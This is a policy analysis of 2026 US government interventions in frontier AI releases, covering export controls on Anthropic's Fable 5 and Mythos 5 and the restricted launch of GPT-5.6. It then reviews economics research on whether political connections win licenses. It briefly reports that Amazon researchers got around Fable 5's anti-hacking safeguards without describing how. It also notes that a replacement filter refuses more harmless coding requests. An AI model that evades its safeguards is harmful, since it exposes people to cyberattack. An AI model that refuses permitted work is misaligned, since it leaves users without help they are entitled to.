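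The practical case for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models come from China, whose labs are unlikely to volunteer for NSA review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. That argument doesn't explain why officials would exempt American open models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on open weights, and all three attended the August meeting, but that doesn't show they won the exemption.

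The administration's defenders gave two reasons for secrecy: national security and the likelihood that the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted in The Daily Signal that the government might have to classify its benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Tillipman makes the same distinction between tests and standards. The second reason is particularly weak because agencies routinely amend published rules.

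In October, Conner asked whether the framework stops American companies from sharing their models with other governments. As of early December, there were no news reports that the White House had released the document.

### Who approves the trusted partners

Developers made their own lists of early users before the government got involved. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. The Next Web reported in July that such lists would now need explicit government approval. The change had begun a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

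This goes further than the order, under which a developer and the government "collaborate" to select partners. The White House replied, as it did to CNBC, that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve releases. Both accounts can be literally true, because approving who may use a model early is different from approving its release. But the distinction matters little in practice when only partners may use the model, since a hospital network that officials strike off the list cannot use it.

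Observers with very different politics already doubted that the program was voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, described the program on June 26 as a preapproval regime that companies could not in practice refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told 高 that it amounts to a "soft compliance" system, because a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. Her description also explains why a request alone can be enough. OpenAI received its request two weeks after Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

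The government has not explained how an organization gets onto the list, which The Information found companies were eager to join. Axios could not determine whether foreign governments qualify.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to a separate voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump had also told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the name of the body that followed.

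Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump promised it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

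On December 3 the task force met the six companies and set deadlines for their promises. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

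Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines do add some, because a missed deadline is easier to notice than an unmet goal with no date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

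So far the force's public work has dealt with how companies supervise themselves, while the officials who run the June order still handle individual releases. The two roles could easily merge, because Clayton's post gives him oversight of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director sets the threshold for a covered model.

### A release in the autumn

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 and at first gave it only to selected cyber defenders. According to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google planned to extend access gradually to trusted partners through its own Fairwind Program, was taking part in the government's voluntary testing before release, and promised everyone else the model "as soon as possible". Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini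 4 Carbon is now available*). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) also describes a limited release to cybersecurity companies first.

The sequence closely matches the order, and Google had built Carbon partly to find and repair software vulnerabilities, the ability that worries officials. Officials may have asked Google to hold the model back, or Google may have chosen to, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, before the order existed. Companies have their own good reasons to give defenders access first, so a staged release is poor evidence of government pressure unless the company or an official confirms it.

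### The five tests

The table applies the first four tests to the three ways in which officials have controlled access to models.

| Test | Review under the June order | Trusted-partner list | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria | No: classified benchmark, unpublished framework | No | The regulations are public, but not the reasons for applying them to a given model |
| Who decides | The NSA's director sets the threshold; several offices review | Officials approve, according to press reports | The Commerce Department |
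| Written reasons | Not required; officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Not required | A confidential letter with legal citations and little explanation |
| Appeal | None in the order | None in the order | A lawsuit, with limited grounds |

The American system's criteria are less public than China's. A startup that missed the August meeting can learn what score would make its model a covered one only if officials choose to tell it.

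Nobody is clearly in charge, either. According to 高, the White House had not made any one department or official responsible for the framework in August, and the National Cyber Director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together. The intelligence director joined them in October. Shared responsibility can prevent one official from abusing the power, but it also lets a company that is unhappy with one office try another, which favors companies whose contacts help them know which office to approach.

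The government gives few public reasons for its decisions, and there are few ways to appeal them. The public knows what was in the June letter because Bloomberg published it four days later. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which is standard wording for executive orders but leaves a rejected partner without recourse. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review of agency actions, so challengers have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

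Of the three methods, the benchmark is probably the least affected by the name swap, because a model's score does not depend on who built it. An "is informed" letter offers less protection. It binds only the company that receives it, so officials have to decide whether to write to each rival, whereas a public list entry for powerful models would bind every company that built one. Officials may have had a good reason to write to Anthropic alone in June, if no competitor had released a comparable model. The way to check is to see whether the next company with an equally capable model gets the same letter.

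The partner list gives officials the most room for favors because there is no standard measure of who deserves early access. An official choosing between two banks, or two software companies, has to judge which one is more trustworthy and more important to the country's security, and a good relationship with the administration can easily be mistaken for trustworthiness or importance.

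## Did personal ties or security risk decide the US cases of 2026?

In the first half of 2026, the White House had much better relations with OpenAI than with Anthropic. Anthropic had been in an open fight with the administration since February. OpenAI had a new Pentagon contract, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat next to President Trump at the G7 summit in June. Yet officials held back the strongest new models of both companies that same month, two weeks apart. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic influenced what followed, so it is a useful place to start in judging how much officials acted on the danger of the models and how much on their relations with the people involved.

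### The contract dispute

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. In early 2026 it wanted a new contract that would let it use them for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never applied the label to an American business before.

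OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory reports that Altman admitted the move looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The security argument for the designation is that a supplier who limits what its model will do could make a military operation fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defended the designation on those grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but not that a mission-critical vendor should keep control over lawful military uses. The risk to operations is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason for the other measures, since a uniform manufacturer does not endanger a mission by using Claude for its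 payroll.

The government's later behavior also fits poorly with the idea that it feared the product. Gregory notes that the military was still using Claude to choose targets in Iran a week after the ban. By early May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

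Two courts heard Anthropic's challenges because Hegseth had invoked two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports Lin's view that officials cannot treat national security as a "blank check" for punishing their critics. She called the government's record "slim". She also blocked the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors.

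A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to pause the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision.

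The two courts disagree about the motive for the designation, though they considered largely the same events. The Washington court was not reviewing the wider measures. Those measures are the strongest evidence of retaliation in any of the 2026 cases, because the Pentagon's worry about its own operations cannot explain them.

The name swap tests whether another company that refused the same terms would have met the same response. That depends partly on what OpenAI signed. If its contract kept limits like Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished one company for a position it accepted from another. If OpenAI agreed to any lawful use, the Pentagon had an ordinary reason to prefer it, though not to ban Anthropic from so much else.

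### The canceled signing

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on frontier models the next afternoon. Officials called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had phoned the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said he did so "unbeknownst to anybody". Sacks reportedly told Trump that people in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

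Access to the president explains the timing almost completely. The models had not become any safer between Wednesday, when officials thought the order was ready to sign, and Thursday. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allied figures had less success. Days earlier they had urged the president to make testing mandatory, but he did not.

It is less clear that the call changed the policy. One source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so Sacks may only have reminded him of an opinion he already held. Trump signed the order twelve days later. It kept the voluntary review but gave officials less time to test each model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took the danger from frontier models seriously, had reportedly wanted it signed all along, so concern about risk probably brought the order back. The shorter testing period matches what the companies wanted, but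 there is no public record of who asked for it.

The cancellation also affected every developer alike, so unlike Northfield's twelve days, it was not a favor to one of them. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who write for the legal publication Lawfare, saw it as a sign of something worse than disorganization: the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. They supported the order and considered it about as mild as a serious response could be. They wrote that American policy depended on whomever the president had talked to last, and predicted that without a settled procedure, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. Less than three weeks later the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, although by then Trump had signed the order.

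### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 when its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards against its use for hacking. They promptly told Anthropic.

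On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials that was scheduled for another purpose. He mentioned the flaw, and the officials suggested taking it to Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department sent its letter, and by 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide.

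Officials say Anthropic's own conduct led to the export controls. They checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They urged the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, says that officials gave the company 24 hours and that Amodei took 75 minutes to come to the phone. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and several sources said officials had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the new order.

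Anthropic's account differs on nearly every point. People close to the company say it had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection, its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and the first call gave them 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. One of them told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's evidence as verbal and the flaw as narrow, and calls the affair a misunderstanding. It adds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded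 in technical facts".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides say that officials asked for the models to be withdrawn and that Anthropic did not immediately agree. A chief executive may think it responsible to ask for evidence before withdrawing a product from millions of customers, while an official who believes the NSA has confirmed a threat may see that request as stalling.

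On the flaw itself, the public evidence favors Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that at least eight other models, some much weaker and two of them OpenAI's, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the government's response did not match its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to be lifted. This evidence is not neutral, since Moussouris received the report from Anthropic and CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic's post. But the government has not published the NSA's analysis, so there is no opposing evidence to compare it with.

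The officials had a better security argument that did not depend on the flaw. Anthropic itself says that no other model is as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, and that only the best human experts can compete with it. The company had also alarmed the security agencies by how it shared the earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that officials approved a list of 111 organizations for early access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off quickly when asked, according to a source close to the company. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter was based on the same worry, that the models might reach foreign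 military intelligence.

Given this history, the controls would plausibly have come eventually without Jassy. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Kessler may be right about the reason, but the call still seems to have determined the timing. The letter came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. An academic who found the same flaw would have reported it to Anthropic and perhaps to CAISI, but would have been very unlikely to reach the treasury secretary that afternoon.

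Favoritism doesn't easily explain Amazon's part, because Jassy's call hurt a company in which Amazon had a large stake. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern. Officials wrote only to Anthropic, and they gave two different reasons. One official told Axios that no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set. Another told The Information, which covered the phone call in *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, that the directive was particular to Anthropic's response. The first reason would apply to any company that built a model as strong. (Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos, but Mythos 5 was newer and, by Anthropic's description, ahead of everything else.) The second is about the company, and officials could easily apply it more strictly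 to one they already disliked.

Administration officials had reasons to dislike Anthropic. Sacks had called the company "woke" and later, in October 2025, accused it of "regulatory capture" by "fear-mongering". The Pentagon dispute had made relations worse. None of this proves that Bessent or Lutnick acted from spite, but it may help explain why they gave Anthropic hours to respond rather than, say, a week.

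After negotiations, the department let a set of approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious flaws and a share of its computing power for joint research. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick cited Anthropic's coordination commitments in his final letter as the basis for lifting the controls and reserved the right to bring them back.

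Lutnick addressed the first letter to Amodei, but the last went to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer and a cofounder, who had replaced Amodei in the talks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes an Axios report that officials were happier as a result. This is the closest the affair came to a name swap, with the same company and underlying model but a different negotiator. However, Anthropic also changed its safeguards and its promises during those weeks, so nobody can say how much Brown's manner contributed to the outcome.

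### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing its next model to officials before Anthropic took Fable down. On June 24 Altman discussed it with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source in the article said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials were treating it as they would any model that capable.

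OpenAI complied, saying in its June 26 announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman later called the process "very productive" in a television interview, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, though by then he had every reason to be polite.

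| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when officials stepped in | Fable public for three days; Mythos with selected partners | Not yet released |
| Notice given | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account; 24 hours by officials' reported account | Request before launch, after at least two weeks of contact |
| Instrument | Export-control letter threatening civil and criminal penalties | Request from two White House offices |
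| Length of restriction | 18 days; 14 for Mythos 5's approved US partners | About 12 days, with approved partners using the model throughout |
| Conditions for release | New filter, earlier government access, prompt reporting; controls can return | None published |

OpenAI got the gentler treatment in every row, but most of the differences can be explained without favoritism. Anthropic's model was already public, so officials could not ask for a delay, and withdrawing a public model is bound to be more disruptive than postponing one. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, so officials could rely on a request. The six-day difference in the length of the two restrictions means little because the companies had different problems to fix. The conditions are harder to compare because Anthropic published its promises and OpenAI may have made some in private.

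### Favor, retaliation or risk

The GPT-5.6 case is the best evidence that risk mattered. If officials had been using the security argument only to hurt Anthropic because they disliked it, they would have had no need to hold back its main rival, OpenAI, two weeks later. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called this "decent evidence" that the government was not just targeting Anthropic. Mowshowitz partly agrees but still expects Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI.

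That seems about right, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The restriction on OpenAI shows that being on good terms with the president did not exempt the company. It does not show that a friend and a critic would get the same notice or penalties for the same conduct. Officials might also have had a political reason to restrict OpenAI. They had just told the world that Fable was too dangerous for foreigners to use, and a company had sued over the letter on June 23. Approving a comparable model from OpenAI that week would have made the first decision look like a vendetta. There is no direct evidence that officials reasoned this way, but concern for appearances could have led them to restrict OpenAI even if they favored it.

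The Center for American Progress reaches a similarly mixed judgment on Fable and Mythos. It concedes that the intervention may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it argues that the administration's record of pursuing its enemies, its quarrel with Anthropic and its secrecy leave little reason to trust its explanation. This is a fair argument about how much scrutiny officials deserve, but a history of retaliation elsewhere does not establish that this intervention was retaliatory.

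Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute puts less weight on the people in charge. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) objects that nobody outside government knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough. Londoño dislikes formal approval systems such as the one for drugs but thinks this informal one is worse, because a drug regulator at least has to give technical reasons that a company can contest. Londoño argues that the informal system leaves room for retaliation and "subjective cronyism", and this claim is well supported. Londoño also claims that companies refusing the tests will probably face retaliation, but the only evidence is Anthropic's case, and Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch.

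Some people outside the administration have also defended the intervention. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, told Axios that the administration's efforts to set rules for powerful models were "the right thing" given where matters stood, but that the country should never have been in that position. Axios also quotes a source who believes that an agreed scale for the severity of safeguard flaws might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the source is right, much of the apparent hostility in June was a disagreement between officials and a company about how serious a danger was, when they had no agreed way to measure it.

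The evidence best supports a combination of security risk and personal ties, with each explaining different parts of the cases. The new models' hacking abilities explain why officials were watching the models and held back OpenAI as well. Personal access explains the timing of events on May 21 and June 12. Bad relations probably explain some of the harshness toward Anthropic in June, and very likely the breadth of the Pentagon's measures in the spring. The judgment about the Pentagon is the most secure, because it rests on measures that the stated risk does not account for, and a federal judge who examined the record reached the same conclusion.

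The cases offer little further evidence on whether personal ties or security risk decided them. Only two were decisions to restrict a release, and the two companies differed in many ways besides their standing at the White House. Only one had already launched its model, and one had shared an earlier model more widely than officials expected. Their models and safeguards also differed, and OpenAI, which went second, could draw on the experience of the first case. Any of these differences could explain why one company got 90 minutes' notice and the other two weeks of conversation, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

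A company's standing with officials is also hard to separate from its conduct. OpenAI previewed its model early, and a fair examiner should reward that kind of cooperation. But early cooperation is easier for a company whose chief executive can talk directly to the commerce secretary, and a company that the government is fighting in court has reasons to be guarded. Even perfect records of who called whom would not fully separate the effects of standing and conduct.

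Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the route in the June order. That makes it unlikely that a company the president favors will launch a model as strong as Mythos 5 and then refuse to withdraw it, which would be the best test of the favoritism charge.

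## Do politically connected companies win more licenses?

Two restricted releases in the United States and a Chinese list that omits failed filings are too little evidence to show whether connected companies do better. Other permission systems have better records. Governments grant thousands of tariff exemptions, stock-market listings and public contracts, and economists have used the results to measure the value of political connections. A political connection is a tie between a company and people in power, such as donations, state ownership or a former official on the board.

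### Tariff exemptions and campaign donations

Starting in July 2018, the first Trump administration put tariffs on nearly all goods imported from China. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. Officials said they would consider whether the tariff would significantly harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. Neither Congress nor an inspector general supervised the decisions effectively.

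In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed 7,015 tariff exemption applications from publicly traded companies. Officials approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6 percent. The researchers measured each company's political connections by its lobbying and its donations to Republicans and to Democrats through political action committees. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so a company can hardly have donated to win an exemption. They controlled for each company's size, finances and industry, the type of product and the official criteria.

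An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) in donations to Republicans, the president's party, raised a company's chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in Democratic donations lowered it by 3.40 points, and the same increase in lobbying raised it by 2.15 points. These are large differences because the average chance was 14.6 percent. The net effect on the program was more modest. The economists estimate that officials would have approved 94 fewer applications, or 928 in total, without any political spending. That difference is the number of approvals gained through political spending minus the number lost because of it.

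The penalty for Democratic donations is the most telling result. Officials may approve more requests from companies that lobby a lot in good faith, because those companies explain their case better. But officials can't learn from a donation to a Democrat whether a company can buy its valves outside China.

The main threat to this conclusion is that companies choose whom to support, so Republican donors might cluster in industries or states that the administration wanted to protect for other reasons. Fotak and colleagues tested this by leaving out heavily Republican states, leaving out the industries that give most to Republicans, and comparing companies within the same state. The donation results held each time, although the lobbying effect became too weak to distinguish from chance in the within-state comparison. The donation results also held in cases where several companies had applied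 for the same product code and received different answers, a comparison about as close to the name swap as real data can get.

The evidence on the official criteria is weaker. The economists estimate that products on a list of China's strategic priorities were 67 percentage points less likely to win an exemption, because officials almost never approved them. But the paper's averages show that 62 percent of approved applications concerned products on that list, compared with 35 percent of rejected ones. These findings can't both be right, which undermines the claim that an official criterion mattered more than anything else. The problem doesn't undermine the donation results, which also appear in a version of the analysis without this variable. The study also covers only one administration, as the economists acknowledge in a brief for the Cato Institute.

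Steel and aluminum importers went through a different process, run by the Commerce Department, which posted applications for public comment and worked under an inspector general. Across 14,671 requests, Fotak and colleagues found no relation between political spending and approval, and they credit the stronger oversight. That is plausible, but the department approved almost 89 percent of these requests, so connected companies had much less to gain. Different officials also made the decisions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the inspector general mattered.

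### Stock listings and the auditors on the committee

Chinese companies used to need approval from a committee at the national securities regulator to list their shares. In June 2020 Shenzhen's board for growth companies switched to registration. A committee run by the stock exchange now checks whether an applicant has made the required disclosures, and investors judge the company. The main board kept the old system at first, so researchers could compare the two.

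Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Registration Reform and the Role of Political Connections*, studied 1,364 applications from non-state-owned companies between 2016 and 2021. They counted a company as connected if its chief executive, chairman or any director had worked in government or sat in China's legislature or its advisory counterpart. They counted withdrawn applications as failures, which makes sense where applicants who expect a refusal can withdraw first.

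| System | Connected companies that passed | Other companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the regulator | 89.4% of 442 | 73.9% of 663 |
| Registration with the exchange | 93.2% of 73 | 97.3% of 186 |

Under the old system, connected companies passed 15.5 percentage points more often than unconnected ones. Under registration that advantage disappeared, and unconnected companies passed slightly more often, though the difference could easily be chance. These raw rates are a better guide than the paper's headline claim that connections raise the likelihood of approval by 78.9 percent. Wu and Zhou got that number by misreading a coefficient from a model of odds. The coefficient means that a connected company's odds of approval were a little more than twice as high as an unconnected company's.

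The advantage came from connected directors rather than connected chief executives and chairmen. Wu and Zhou explain that companies usually appoint connected directors shortly before applying, and that these directors leave soon after the company lists. A founder who once worked in government, by contrast, is connected mostly by chance. If they are right, a company can acquire a connection when it needs one.

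The reform may have moved the favoritism instead of ending it. On the new committee, accounting firms hold 28 percent of the seats and officials from the regulator hold 18 percent. Rules forbid direct ties between committee members and applicants. But applicants hire underwriters, the investment banks that manage share sales, and underwriters bring business to accounting firms. Wu and Zhou checked whether the applicant's underwriter had worked, in the previous four years, with an accounting firm that had someone on the committee. This connection made no measurable difference under the old system, but it raised the odds of approval about twelvefold under registration.

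That number is imprecise. The raw rates imply that only about ten of the 259 applicants failed under registration, so two or three different decisions might have changed the result a great deal. Underwriters with many contacts may also attract stronger clients or prepare better files. The finding is best read as a warning that when a reform takes officials out of a decision, applicants will likely have a reason to seek influence over whoever replaces them.

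### When officials are afraid of looking corrupt

A crackdown on favors can also change who receives them. *Favor With Fear* (Li and Liu, 2023) examined Chinese government purchasing before and after Xi Jinping launched his anticorruption campaign in late 2012. The study used machine learning to build a database of published contracts, which it matched to 2,878 companies publicly traded between 2008 and 2018. It used state ownership as its measure of political connection. Officials could steer a contract in many ways, such as choosing a method without open bidding or writing requirements that suited one supplier.

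After the campaign began, the advantage of state-owned companies over private ones grew by about 20 percent in contract volume and 52 percent in contract value. Li and Liu put the total at 194.4 billion yuan ($28.6 billion) over six years. They attribute this to officials' fear that a contract with a private company could look like the result of a bribe, whereas hardly anyone would suspect an official who bought from the state. Interviews with officials, purchasing agencies and managers supported this explanation. The quality of winning bidders fell, and the productivity gap between state-owned and private companies widened.

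Xi's government also favored state-owned companies in other ways, which could have produced the same trend. But Li and Liu found that during the campaign the shift was stronger in provinces that central inspectors were visiting, which a nationwide preference would not explain. They also tested and rejected explanations based on company performance, local policy trends, strained budgets and geopolitical tension. Some of the increase may still have been ordinary prudence, since a cautious buyer could legitimately prefer a supplier that the state will keep in business.

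If Li and Liu are right, the officials were protecting themselves rather than helping friends, and nobody had asked them for a favor. Their decisions still fail the name swap, because a different name on the same application would have changed the outcome. Punishing favoritism more harshly may therefore lead officials to favor whichever applicant is easiest to defend choosing.

### Are connected companies simply better?

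A well-run company may write good applications and also find it easy to recruit former officials and afford donations. If so, officials who approve it more often are only recognizing quality, and the 15.5-point gap in Chinese listings would not show favoritism. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Earlier research that Wu and Zhou cite found that connected companies' finances, governance and innovation improved no more than those of other companies after listing. The tariff study found a penalty for donating to Democrats, and such donations are unlikely to make a company's applications worse.

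Researchers can test the objection more directly when a company suddenly loses its patron. If an official falls from power for reasons unrelated to the company, the company still has the same engineers and factories, so any change in its behavior is more likely to come from the lost connection. *Do political connections stifle firm innovation?* (Zhong and Zheng, 2025) studies the unexpected removal of high-ranking Chinese officials in anticorruption campaigns between 1999 and 2015. It compares companies that lost a connection with companies that did not, before and after each removal.

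The companies that lost connections filed significantly more patent applications afterward, especially in highly competitive markets and among companies that already had a large stock of knowledge. However, the increase did not necessarily lead to more granted patents. These companies may have been relying on their patron instead of inventing, and started to compete once the patron was gone. Or they may have needed a new way to impress officials and investors, and filed weaker applications to look innovative. The lack of a clear rise in granted patents fits the second explanation somewhat better.

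Either way, the connection was changing what companies did, so it was more than a sign of a good company. The study measured patents, not permits, so it does not show that these companies had been winning permits they did not deserve. Losing a patron to a corruption inquiry can also scare off lenders and attract investigators, which could change a company's plans too. Quality may therefore still explain some of the listing gap, but it is a poor explanation for the partisan pattern in tariff exemptions.

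### A license with a price

The Commerce Department, which sent the June letter to Anthropic, also licenses exports of AI chips. In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from shipping its H20 chip to China on security grounds, then reversed itself in July. In August, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that Nvidia and its rival AMD would each give the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China in return for export licenses. According to Fortune (2025), Trump said he had wanted 20 percent and credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with negotiating him down.

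By late 2025 the government was letting Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to vetted Chinese customers for a 25 percent fee. Huang told lawmakers under oath on December 1, 2026, that Trump first demanded 50 percent and decided on 25 after Huang suggested 15 (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same fee for the company's advanced Blackwell chips.

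Here the company pays for its license, which is neither approval by rules nor quite a favor. Anyone who pays a posted price gets permission, so the decision can stay the same when one company's name is swapped for another's. AMD paid the same 15 percent as Nvidia, which suggests that the price did not depend on the company, at least once it had been set.

If the H20 was harmless enough to sell (Trump called it "obsolete"), Nvidia should have received its license without a fee. If it was dangerous, taking 15 percent of the revenue did not change what a Chinese laboratory could do with it. A fee could be reasonable for a chip that poses a moderate risk, because it would compensate the public for bearing that risk, much as a pollution tax does. But officials would have to set the fee according to the danger, and nothing in Huang's or Trump's account of the bargaining suggests that they did.

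Negotiating the price also brings favoritism back at an earlier stage. Huang could bargain with the president in person, which a small chip designer could not do. If somebody else had negotiated, Nvidia and AMD might both have paid more or had no deal. As with the exemption that drafters shaped around Northfield's training run, companies are treated equally only after one of them has influenced the terms. The government also gains a financial reason to approve sales, which makes it harder to judge whether they are safe.

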